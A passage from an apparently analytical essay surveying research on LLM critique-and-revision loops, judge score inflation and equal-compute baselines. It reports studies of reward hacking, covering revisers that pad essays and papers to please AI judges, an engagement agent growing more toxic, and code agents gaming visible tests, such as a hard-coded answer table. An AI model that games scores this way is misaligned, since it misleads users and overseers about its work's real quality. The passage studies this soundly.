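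Suppose a generator writes eight drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.42 on average, so the winning draft scores about $1.42 \times 1.41 \approx 2.0$ above a typical one. Quality and appeal enter the score in the same way, so each contributes half of this gain, or about 1.0. An expert would see a real improvement in quality, but only half as large as the rise in the judge's score.

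Revision can produce the same score in a different way. Suppose a reviser starts from a typical draft and makes four rounds of changes, each of which adds 0.5 to appeal and nothing to quality. The score again rises by 2.0, but quality does not change. If each round instead adds 0.6 to appeal and lowers quality by 0.1, perhaps because the padding hides a useful point, the score still rises by 2.0 while quality falls by 0.4.

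| How the answer gets its higher score | Judge gain | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of eight drafts | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Four revisions that add only appeal | 2.0 | 0 |
| Four revisions that add appeal at a small cost in quality | 2.0 | −0.4 |

Someone who saw only the judge's scores could not tell these three cases apart. A reviser can make a draft more appealing to the judge without improving it. Selection does better here because it can only choose among existing drafts, and some of those score highly because they are good.

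Even for selection, the real share of the gain is one half only because quality and appeal vary equally. In general, the share is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_A^2},$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_A$ are the two standard deviations. If the drafts differ only half as much in quality as in appeal, picking the best of eight raises the score by about 1.6 but quality by only 0.3. This may be the normal situation with a strong generator whose drafts are all fairly good.

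Appeal is also harder to detect than the random noise behind the winner's curse. If the same judge scores the drafts again, a lucky draft will probably lose its advantage, but an appealing one will keep it. Separating $A$ from $Q$ takes an evaluator with different tastes, such as an expert.

This model's weak point is its assumption that quality and appeal are unrelated. A critic's request for a clearer explanation may lead to a change that both raises the judge's score and helps the reader. Wahi (2026) also points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an inaccurate score can be harmless. A judge that scores every answer one point too high still ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing by its score is safe. The danger comes from errors that favour changes the reviser can easily make.

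Optimizing harder for a flawed score can improve answers at first and then make them worse. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which, if the judge's criteria are far enough from the truth, drawing more than an optimal number of samples makes the chosen answers worse. An experiment with a small Llama model on school mathematics problems showed a similar turning point. So reward hacking is possible in a critique loop, but how often it happens, and how badly, depends on what revisers change.

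### The essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, first showed that a critique loop could raise its own score while human readers, using the same criteria, saw no matching improvement. Earlier work had also found inflated scores, but mostly by comparing outputs with reference answers rather than asking people.

The researchers started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One model acted as both the author, which rewrote the essay, and the judge, which gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10. The judge is a critic as in the earlier sections, but its scores were also used to measure progress. Both roles received the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth of ideas, vivid detail and the writer's voice, along with an overall score. The loop ran for five rounds, so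 each essay had six versions including the original.

The team also independently varied whether the author and the judge saw one or three previous rounds of the conversation, which gave four combinations. They ran 23 essays through each combination with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, producing 92 sequences per model.

To get human scores, the researchers hired 23 native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three annotators graded each essay, using the same rubric the models used. They saw one essay at a time, without the feedback that had led to it, and nobody graded two versions from the same sequence. This is close to blind expert review, at least for a task where a humanities teacher counts as an expert.

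With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other parts of the rubric, the human scores stopped improving after the first revision or fell toward the end. This is roughly what the sceptics would expect, since a model can fix punctuation without knowing more about the student's life but cannot add true, vivid details it doesn't have.

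In one of the paper's sample sequences, small revisions raised the scores of an essay about a student who tries to lead a choral speaking team. The first revision mostly reworded existing sentences, yet the judge raised the score for detail from 5 to 8. The judge then asked for deeper reflection, and the author added two general sentences to the end, beginning "This experience shaped my understanding of leadership". The score for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged and the judge lowered the score for detail from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in these scores is noise.

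The gap was smaller with GPT-4. It still scored the middle versions higher than the annotators did, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result does show that revising an essay five times doesn't always cause the decline seen with GPT-3.5.

Two other findings complicate this explanation. When the researchers had a fresh copy of the judge score each essay without the conversation history, using the same model and rubric, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge and the annotators was also clear only when the author and the judge saw the same number of previous rounds. It appeared when both saw one round and grew when both saw three, but it was not statistically significant when one saw three and the other saw one.

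Pan and colleagues propose that the two roles share blind spots because they are the same model, and that a shared history leads both toward text that they wrongly rate highly. The fresh judge's scores are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because a new copy of GPT-3.5 should also have overrated essays that exploited a blind spot in GPT-3.5. The inflation seems to have come more from the conversation than from the essays. A judge that can see its own advice and the author's attempt to follow it may be rewarding the attempt. But that doesn't explain the second finding, because a judge with three rounds of history could see its earlier advice whatever the author saw. With only 23 essays in each combination, the study could also have missed a moderate gap, so the difference between shared and unshared histories may be less sharp than it looks.

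Most of the judge-scored gains in earlier sections came from a judge outside the loop, such as GPT-5.2 in Microsoft's test or GPT-4o in the comparison of Llama and Gemma. In the essay experiment, that kind of judge largely agreed with people, so the experiment gives more reason to distrust a critic's scores during the loop than a separate judge's verdict at the end. The scores in doubt include any that decide when to stop or which version to keep.

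### Newer models and fresh judges

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the essay experiment with current models and human raters. In the closest recent studies, language models revise scientific papers in response to AI reviews, but these studies have no human ratings for comparison.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 60 submissions to a machine learning conference, giving them an AI-written review of each. They used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 as rewriters, and the same two models plus Claude Sonnet 4.5 as reviewers. Across all combinations of models and prompts, one automatic rewrite raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale and cost about 25 cents per paper.

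The reviewers judged the finished document, so the gain came from a fresh judge, and it appeared with both Claude and the GPT models. This weakens the reassurance from the essay experiment. The rewriter could not run new experiments, and its rewrites used many more hedging words such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust". Baumann and colleagues conclude that the rewrites gamed the reviewers. They say the more substantive additions were mostly interpretations with no basis in the results, which would make a paper worse. However, a rewrite can also make a paper clearer, and word counts cannot rule that out.

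A loop with more rounds had a surprisingly weak effect. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran ten rounds of review and editing on 984 papers submitted to a computational linguistics venue. Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, was both reviewer and editor. They tried three sets of editing instructions. One allowed only superficial changes, one neither encouraged nor forbade deeper changes, and one permitted anything that might get the paper accepted, including invented results. They also had the model score the unedited papers repeatedly to measure how much the scores varied without any edits.

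| Editing instructions | Score fell, % | No change, % | Score rose, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 28 | 45 | 27 |
| Superficial changes only | 22 | 42 | 36 |
| Deeper changes neither encouraged nor forbidden | 25 | 44 | 31 |
| Anything, including invented results | 28 | 36 | 36 |

Superficial editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose without any edits, so much of that figure is noise. A fairer measure is the share of papers whose scores rose minus the share whose scores fell, which was 14 percentage points with superficial edits and about zero without edits. The difference is statistically significant but small. Allowing the model to invent results did no better, possibly because it rarely did so. It mostly added material about methods, which may have introduced inconsistencies that were flagged in the next review.

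Each review in this loop was based on the current paper rather than on a growing conversation. The modest effect is therefore consistent with the essay experiment, where inflation needed a shared history, although a small model may also just be bad at finding out what reviewers like. Hatzel and colleagues caution that some of the superficial edits reorganised large parts of a paper, which could be a real improvement, and that no human reviewed the edited versions.

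*LLM-REVal* (2025), another study of AI-guided revision, included a small human check. Its researchers examined 22 pairs of original and revised papers to see whether the revisions had addressed the reviewers' complaints, and the results were consistent with the higher scores. This is mild evidence against pure score-chasing, but it shows only that the reviser followed the critique, which a reviser that was merely pleasing its judge would also do.

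*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in professional work. A model judge scored patent drafts for nine inventions and sent its criticisms back to the drafting model. Over four rounds, the judge's average score for drafts from GPT-5.6 Sol's fastest mode rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10. When the researchers asked the model to improve its draft without showing it the criticisms, the score rose to 6.33. The criticisms therefore added about 0.4 points, and the same judge wrote the criticisms and awarded the points.

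A patent attorney independently scored some of the study's drafts. Across 22 comparisons, the attorney's scores tracked the judge's closely on the quality of the figures (a correlation of 0.83) but hardly at all on the strength of the claims, which define what the patent protects (0.10). With one attorney and so few drafts, the second correlation is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, a revision loop could raise the judge's score for the claims without raising the attorney's. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn against treating gains in the judge's scores as gains in professional quality.

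Adding human raters does not always solve the problem. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes and revises content for brands, compared four effects as measured by a model and by two human reviewers, and only one went in the same direction in both. The reviewers agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, so their scores cannot show whether the model's or the reviewers' measurements were wrong.

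### Costs that the score leaves out

In the essay experiment, people and models used the same rubric but disagreed about how well the essays met it. A loop can also do well on its stated goal while causing harm that nobody asked the judge to measure. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024; a different Pan) gives the example of an agent that writes Twitter posts to increase engagement. The agent looks back at its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity.

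The paper distinguishes two routes to such side effects. In *output refinement*, the model uses feedback to rewrite what it has produced, as in the Twitter example. In *policy refinement*, the feedback changes how the agent acts more generally. A critique loop for written answers is output refinement. If its rubric rewards completeness but does not penalise length, each round may add another caveat until a busy doctor or lawyer can no longer find the main point. The expert could then prefer the first draft even if the judge assessed completeness accurately.

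Pan, Jones and colleagues also argue that tests on a fixed set of inputs miss these effects, because the harm develops through repeated feedback. That is a reason to evaluate a critique pipeline's answer after the last round, rather than assume that a critic that gives good advice once will still do so the fifth time.

In a third kind of failure, the judge's scores rise but the agent gets no better at its real task. Wahi ran systems that used a model judge to improve the standing instructions of agents that review contracts and check compliance. In one case, new instructions taught the agent to explain its decisions in the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in identifying actual defects did not change. Wahi's test suites had only 9 to 100 cases each, and this is one engineer's account of selected failures,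 so it can't show how common such failures are. But the size of the increase shows how much a judge's score can depend on wording. Revising instructions instead of answers also adds a risk, because a trick that gets into the instructions affects every later answer.

### When the judge is a set of tests

Programming offers a cleaner way to study the problem, because researchers can give an agent one set of tests to work with and keep another hidden. The visible tests stand in for the judge, and the hidden ones for the quality the user wants.

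*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study reprinted in full as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), did this with two benchmarks. In KernelBench, agents try to speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents could see how fast a kernel ran by itself, while the hidden test measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. In ALE-Bench, which contains difficult optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing, the agents saw results on a limited set of cases, and the hidden test used the full set.

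The researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on 43 kernel tasks and 10 ALE-Bench problems, for 100 steps each. At each step, the agent proposed changes, ran the visible test and used the score to choose which version to develop further. In 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not.

The study defines reward hacking so broadly that these percentages don't show the agents were cheating in three-quarters of runs. Its definition would include any kernel that failed to work in the larger program, as well as one that really is faster but makes no measurable difference to a complete model because it accounts for little of the total running time. Improvement on a few visible cases but not on the full set may also be ordinary overfitting. These results still support the claim that a visible score can mislead,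 because the user is no better off in any of these situations.

Refinement can still be useful when the rate is high, because the average can rise considerably even if many individual runs fail to improve. In the original *ALE-Bench* paper (2025), four older models spent four hours refining their programs using feedback from the visible cases, and their average performance rating rose by more than 400 points.

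On KernelBench, the problem grew with the number of steps. The share of tasks whose visible score improved exceeded the share whose hidden score improved by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Part of this growth follows from the definition of hacking, since a run can count only once its visible score has improved, and more runs reach that point with more steps. But the growth also means that most of the later visible improvements did not carry over to the hidden test.

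The researchers then had the model critique itself at some steps. It reviewed the history of the run for signs that it was exploiting the test, and any warning went into the prompts for later steps. On KernelBench, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5% when this review had a 15% chance of happening after each step, and to 59.1% when it happened after each new best score. But chances of 10% and 20% gave no improvement, and it is hard to see why 15% would work when they did not, so the benefit may be fragile. On ALE-Bench, reviewing each new best score raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Self-critique did not reliably reduce score-chasing in this study, perhaps because the visible score still determined which versions survived.

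The main *SpecBench* study used larger programs, with 30 tasks ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the hidden tests combine them. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, and the gap tended to grow with program size.

The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. In one run, an early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent later produced a 2,900-line table that returned stored answers for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher. A keep-if-better rule protected answers from bad revisions in *Refine-n-Judge*,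 but here it replaced a better program with a worse one because the score was wrong.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. Far more often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. This is also the more likely failure in written answers. A reviser can resolve the critic's complaints one by one and still leave an argument that doesn't hold together.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*, which fits the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the essay experiment. Even the best models had some gap. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found a more encouraging result with a similar test on KernelBench tasks. Its system repeatedly rewrote the software around an agent and selected new versions by a numerical grade. The rate of reward hacking fell over successive versions, even though the grade did not measure it.

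## The case that gains come from extra computation or outside information

A revised answer can be better for reasons other than the critique. One round of critique and revision takes three model calls instead of one, and the models usually write several times as much text. Many pipelines also add a search tool, or a second model that can supply information the first one lacks. People who hold this third view accept that some of the gains are real, but argue that a developer could get the same gains, perhaps more cheaply, by asking the generator the question several times, letting it reason for longer, or giving it the tool directly.

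Questions with exact answers are a good place to test where the gains come from. A program can compare the final number with the known one, so the score doesn't depend on a judge who might be swayed by polished writing.

### How one round changes accuracy

Suppose the generator answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly. The critic accepts or rejects each answer, and the reviser gets one attempt at each rejected answer.

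- Wrong answers make up a share $1-a$ of the total. The critic rejects a share $r$ of them, and the reviser repairs a share $p$ of those. Accuracy rises by $(1-a)\,r\,p$.
- Correct answers make up the other $a$. The critic wrongly rejects a share $f$ of them (the *false-rejection rate*), and the reviser spoils a share $d$ of those. Accuracy falls by $a\,f\,d$.

Putting the two together,

$$\text{final accuracy} = a + (1-a)\,r\,p - a\,f\,d.$$

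A wrong answer that becomes a different wrong answer has no effect on the total, and neither does a rejection that the reviser ignores. The round helps only if the second term is larger than the third, which means that

$$a < \frac{rp}{rp + fd}.$$

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for debate. A stronger generator leaves fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct ones to spoil, so a critic that helps a weak generator can harm a strong one even if the rates at which it fixes wrong answers and spoils correct ones don't change.

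### Three critics and the same hundred answers

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) measured every term in this formula. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad problems once each and got 52 right. Three critics then each reviewed all 100 answers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b from a different model family, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. None saw the correct answers. When a critic rejected an answer, Gemini revised it once.

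| Critic | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Repaired | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Spoiled | Final accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% | 668 |
| Same model | 41 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 58% | 2,207 |
| Different family | 27 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 64% | 3,511 |
| Weak model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% | 1,353 |

For self-review, $r = 41/48$, $p = 9/41$, $f = 18/52$ and $d = 3/18$, so the final accuracy is

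$$0.52 + 0.48 \cdot \tfrac{41}{48} \cdot \tfrac{9}{41} - 0.52 \cdot \tfrac{18}{52} \cdot \tfrac{3}{18} = 0.52 + 0.09 - 0.03 = 0.58.$$

The critic from another family gives $0.52 + 0.12 - 0 = 0.64$. The weak critic doubled the cost and changed nothing.

Self-review caught 85% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for gpt-oss-20b, partly because it rejected 59 of the 100 answers. Of the 41 wrong answers it rejected, 23 became different wrong answers and 9 did not change. A model that failed a problem the first time usually failed it again, and its own critique seems to have helped little.

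Gemini also happened to ignore most of the bad advice. It kept its answer in 15 of the 18 cases where self-review had rejected a correct one, and changed the other three to wrong answers. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have been 43%, well below the single pass. At the rates Tanveer observed, self-review would stop helping once the generator was right about 76% of the time. If the reviser had replaced every correct answer the critic rejected with a wrong one, that threshold would have been 35%.

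The 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant (p = 0.0005), but the 6-point gain from self-review is not (p = 0.15). The difference between the two critics' final scores could also be due to chance (p = 0.24). The study's evidence that the two critics reject different answers is much stronger than its evidence that one leads to better results.

Even the 12-point gain doesn't show that critique itself helped. That condition used about five times as many tokens as a single pass, and Tanveer did not compare it with a vote over five separate attempts. The paper also gives no score for gpt-oss-20b working alone. If that model could solve many of the problems that Gemini missed, its critiques may have given Gemini the solutions, and a developer could have asked gpt-oss-20b for the answers directly.

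This is a small study, with one generator, one round of revision and 100 problems of similar difficulty, all with numerical answers. To stay within a provider's rate limit, Tanveer showed the critics only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have led them to reject sound arguments whose early steps they couldn't see. 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so the model probably catches more errors than the table suggests.

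### Why so few rejections become repairs

Models other than Gemini also have low repair rates. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested five models from four families on mathematics and science questions, using both debate and self-correction. In all 14 combinations they analysed, most of the answers that a model changed ended up wrong (53% to 94%). The paper calls any changed answer a "detection", so these figures don't show that the model had identified an error.

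The 53–94% range also makes the changes look more harmful than they were, because it includes wrong answers that became other wrong answers, which doesn't lower accuracy. The harm depends on how many correct answers became wrong. When GPT-4.1 agents debated problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers ended up wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. The paper predicts that extra rounds cannot improve accuracy while most changes end in errors, but its own AIME result is a counterexample.

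On that point the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. It reports that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed about 22% of them, and about a third of those changes ended at the correct answer. That should have raised accuracy by 7 points. Accuracy instead fell by 2 points, so something else in the review must have lowered it by about 9 points. Answers that the grading program couldn't read, which the researchers kept below 6%, could explain only part of that loss. GPT-4.1 probably changed far more correct answers to wrong ones than the paper reports.

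A critique can also fail because the reviser doesn't act on it, a problem Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Precise but Uncoupled*. They ran four systems on 4,181 problems from Omni-MATH, the olympiad-level collection that Tanveer also used. Every agent was a copy of gpt-oss-120b. All but the first system could learn that a submitted answer was wrong and try again.

| System | Tokens per problem | Correct on first submission | Correct after retries |
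|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 18,385 | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| One agent with retries | 48,123 | 57.4% | 78.8% |
| Planner, solver and critic | 400,351 | 72.8% | 85.2% |
| Three peers who discuss one answer | 616,499 | 78.6% | 89.2% |

When the planner system's critic warned of an error, it was right 86% of the time, against 64% for the peers. But a correct and useful warning changed the solver's next answer only 34% of the time in the planner system, compared with 94% in the peer discussion, and the repair rates were 5% and 29% respectively. Ignoring critiques also helped the planner system keep 92% of the correct answers that its critic wrongly objected to, while the peers kept only 71%. In the formula, a reviser that rarely changes its answer lowers both $p$ and $d$.

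Telling the solver to acknowledge each critique lowered the planner system's final accuracy from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge a critique without changing its answer. Placing the critique directly in the solver's working text, rather than in a separate advice field, brought accuracy to 86.3%.

In these results, the multi-agent systems outscored a single agent with retries by 10 to 20 points on harder problems, but by about 2 points at most on the two easiest difficulty levels. However, the planner system repaired only 11% of its wrong first candidates before submitting. A single agent that starts at 57% would reach about 62% with that repair rate, well short of the system's 73%. Most of the planner system's advantage on the first submission therefore seems to have come before any critique, perhaps from the planning step or simply from more reasoning.

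The large gain in the table that used the fewest tokens, from 57.4% to 78.8%, came without a critic, from telling one agent when its answer was wrong. An evaluator with access to reference material supplied that verdict, and an ordinary user's pipeline would have no comparable signal unless the task came with tests. The study also lacks a voting baseline, although the 400,000 tokens the planner system used would have been enough for more than 20 single attempts.

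### Self-correction before and after reasoning models

Huang and colleagues raised this problem soon after Self-Refine appeared. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), they found that a model often did worse when asked to correct its own reasoning without being told whether its answer was right. As Mirzaei (2026) explains in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, they also found that earlier gains often depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop. Stopping this way gives the loop a perfect critic, with $r = 1$ and $f = 0$, so revision can raise accuracy but not lower it. Self-Refine had the same advantage in the test where it revised only wrong answers.

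GPT-4.1's 2-point loss on GPQA Diamond shows that the effect also occurs in a newer model than those in which Huang and colleagues found it. But unlike today's leading models, GPT-4.1 answers without a long reasoning phase. Zhang and colleagues describe how developers train models to reason this way, often by rewarding correct final answers. The model learns to produce a long chain of reasoning and to determine when to stop. It can also start evaluating its own steps without being prompted. Such a model's single-pass answer may therefore already be the result of several internal drafts and checks.

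This makes the baseline harder to beat, and it means a fair comparison has to count the computation used for hidden reasoning. Further review can still help, but the results for gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before answering, depend on the difficulty of the problems. In *Detection Without Correction*, debate among copies of the model raised accuracy only from 80.2% to 80.6% on hard problems from MATH-500, a set of competition questions. Yang and colleagues got much larger gains from the same model on olympiad problems, though with far more tokens.

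### What else the same tokens could buy

An *equal-compute baseline* is a simpler method that gets the same number of tokens or model calls as the pipeline. Exact equality is hard to arrange, since two methods can use the same number of tokens but differ in cost or running time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a practical rule that if the simpler method does at least as well as the pipeline without using more resources, the pipeline's extra structure is not justified. A comparison shows that the structure helps only if the simpler method uses at least as many resources as the pipeline and still does worse.

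Mirzaei applied this kind of test to Self-Refine, using three small Qwen2.5 models and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Self-Refine ran for three rounds of critique and revision, and the baseline used the same number of generated tokens for majority voting.

| Model and benchmark | Single pass, % | Self-Refine, % | Voting, % | Tokens for Self-Refine and for voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
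| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 1,784 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 3,467 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 1,436 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 2,705 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 1,374 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 2,627 |

Voting beat Self-Refine in all six settings, by 3.6 to 6.3 points, and three of the differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In five settings, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single pass, despite using roughly five times the computation. The token counts exclude the text a model reads, which favours Self-Refine because it repeatedly rereads its own drafts.

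Mirzaei also compared two ways of choosing among the same eight answers. With the two smaller models, asking the model to pick the best answer scored 5 to 17 points lower than voting, which takes the most common answer. With the 7B model, the gap was only 1 to 2 points and could be due to chance. Judging improved with model size over this range, but rewriting still did worse than voting at 7B. All three models are far weaker than current ones, so the trend may not continue.

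One reason that rewriting is inefficient is that reading takes up room. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, analyse systems in which everything a model reads and writes has to fit in one window of $W$ tokens. If the question takes $q$ tokens, the model's previous draft $m$ and fixed instructions $c$, a self-refining model has

$$W - q - m - c$$

tokens left for reasoning. With a window of 2,000 tokens, a 200-token question and an 800-token draft, that is less than 1,000. A fresh attempt would have almost 1,800, and it would also supply another vote. Across five open models and four reasoning tasks, Nguyen and colleagues found that voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 comparisons with the same window and number of agents. Debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap nearly disappeared when the window was generous, and current models have windows far larger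 than most questions need, so this cost matters mainly when a developer limits tokens to save money.

The results are less one-sided when agents that exchange answers have larger computation budgets. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, using up to about 20 times the computation of a single pass. With Llama 3.1 70B, a single pass scored 64.3%, voting 68.7% and debate 70.0%. Mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model each write an answer and later copies combine them, reached 71.4%. Self-refinement scored below the single pass however much computation it received.

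Debate's 1.3-point lead over voting is about the size of the standard error on 1,000 questions. Mixture-of-agents has a more convincing lead of 2.7 points, but Wunderlich and colleagues reported the best of many configurations on the same questions, which favours methods with more settings to vary. The lead is also evidence for combining answers rather than for critique, because mixture-of-agents does not require any model to list faults. The method that relied on a model's critique of its own draft came last.

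Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies, including the one by Wunderlich and colleagues, found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single pass and the study also reported a baseline with several samples. In 53 of them, the system did not beat the stronger, multi-sample baseline. It beat that baseline in the other 70, but many of those baselines used fewer tokens than the system, so these wins don't prove that communication helped. Most of the systems used debate, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share of wins lost against the stronger baseline may not be typical of the wider literature.

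The same paper tests whether the content of the messages matters. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions and scored 56.7%, slightly below the 58.1% that voting achieved with fewer tokens. In a placebo version, which scored 55.0%, each agent received messages about a different question, cut or repeated to the same length. Relevant arguments therefore raised the score by less than 2 points over irrelevant ones, well within the noise for a test of this size. A stronger model might make better use of the other agents' arguments. The same design would work just as well for a critique loop, with critiques of other drafts as the placebo.

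A developer can also spend the tokens on one longer chain of reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared this with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. They gave every system the same limit on reasoning tokens and used four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. In their debate design, which is close to a critique pipeline, two models answer, criticise each other's answers and pass everything to a third call that writes the final answer.

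| Limit on reasoning tokens | One model, % | Debate with mutual critique, % |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

In these averages across models and datasets, the single model scores higher at every token limit except the smallest, which is too small for useful reasoning, and the difference is negligible by 5,000 tokens. Debate had its best results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder dataset, where it scored 47.0% with a limit of 5,000 tokens, against 41.9% for the single model. But a prompt that encouraged the single model to analyse the question for longer raised its score to 45.5%, and Tran and Kiela warn that Gemini's token limits are only approximate. They also found that a step-by-step pipeline of several agents overtook the single model when they replaced 70% of the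 input with random words. Dividing the work may help when one model struggles to separate relevant text from noise.

The most favourable result for refinement comes from *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to decide whether to revise again or stop. On problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition, it scored 11.7 points higher than a vote among 20 answers from the same 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with almost the same number of tokens. On most other benchmarks, it matched or beat voting with between half and a twelfth of the tokens. This is good evidence that revision can be a worthwhile use of tokens if a system applies it at the right times. But because *CoRefine* relies on a confidence measure, the result does not show that written critiques would guide revision equally well.

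Together, these comparisons are evidence against the simplest design, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer for a fixed number of rounds. They are much less decisive about whether a capable critic from another model family helps. None of them compares Tanveer's arrangement with a vote that uses the same amount of computation.

### Where new information enters

Extra computation helps a model make better use of the information it already has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents receive the same input and have no tools, their conversation cannot contain any information about the answer that was not in the input. A perfect reasoner would gain nothing from reading the conversation, but real models are imperfect, so it can still help them in the way that more thinking would. The proof assumes that agents add no information beyond what they receive, which is less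 realistic when the agents are different models with different knowledge.

A second experiment shows how much adding a different model can improve debate. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) first tested three copies of Llama 3.1 70B on hard MATH-500 problems. After the first exchange, 89% of the answers the agents changed ended up wrong. Replacing one copy with gpt-oss-120b cut this to 35% and raised accuracy in the last round from 42% to 71%.

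The added model's own ability weakens that argument for critics from other families. In *Detection Without Correction*, gpt-oss-120b scored 80% on the same benchmark before any debate, so asking it alone would probably have beaten the mixed panel. When it joined two copies of GPT-4.1, which scored 76% alone, the share of changes that ended up wrong fell much less, from 74% to 59%. The benefit seems to depend on how much knowledge the new model adds, although two cases are too few to separate the effect of ability from that of different training.

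A mixed team can still make sense if the stronger model is expensive. According to Tanveer, AgentCARD (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, found that teams of different models reached up to 44% higher accuracy than same-model teams of equal cost, and that the role most in need of a strong model varied by domain. This result compares teams with each other, so it doesn't show whether one model could have done as well for the same money.

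Tools bring in information more directly. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tests chains of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents by inserting false numbers. Without checks, the chain corrected 26.6% of the errors. A program that checked the numbers after every agent and passed corrections to the next one raised this to 54.0%. Running the same program only at the end left the rate at 26.3%, because no agent remained to act on its findings. In about a third of the errors the program caught when it ran after every agent, the next agent removed the false number but didn't supply the correct one.

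When a critic opens a cited page or runs a test, the gain depends on outside information that the model could not have produced by thinking harder. But that information improves the text only if a later step can revise it, and a critique loop provides that step. A fair comparison gives the generator the same tool and enough tokens to use it. If the generator then does as well, a separate critic is unnecessary. If it doesn't, perhaps because it rarely checks its own work unless another agent criticizes it, the loop accounts for some of the gain.

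### Answers that nobody can count

The strongest rival in these experiments is voting, which doesn't work for a research report or a legal memo because no two drafts will be the same. A correct final answer also doesn't show that the reasoning is sound, which is what matters in a proof. For open-ended writing, the usual alternative is best-of-*n* sampling. Revision beat sets of separate drafts in both *Refine-n-Judge* and the Self-Refine paper, but the first relied on GPT-4's judgment and the second tested only simple tasks.

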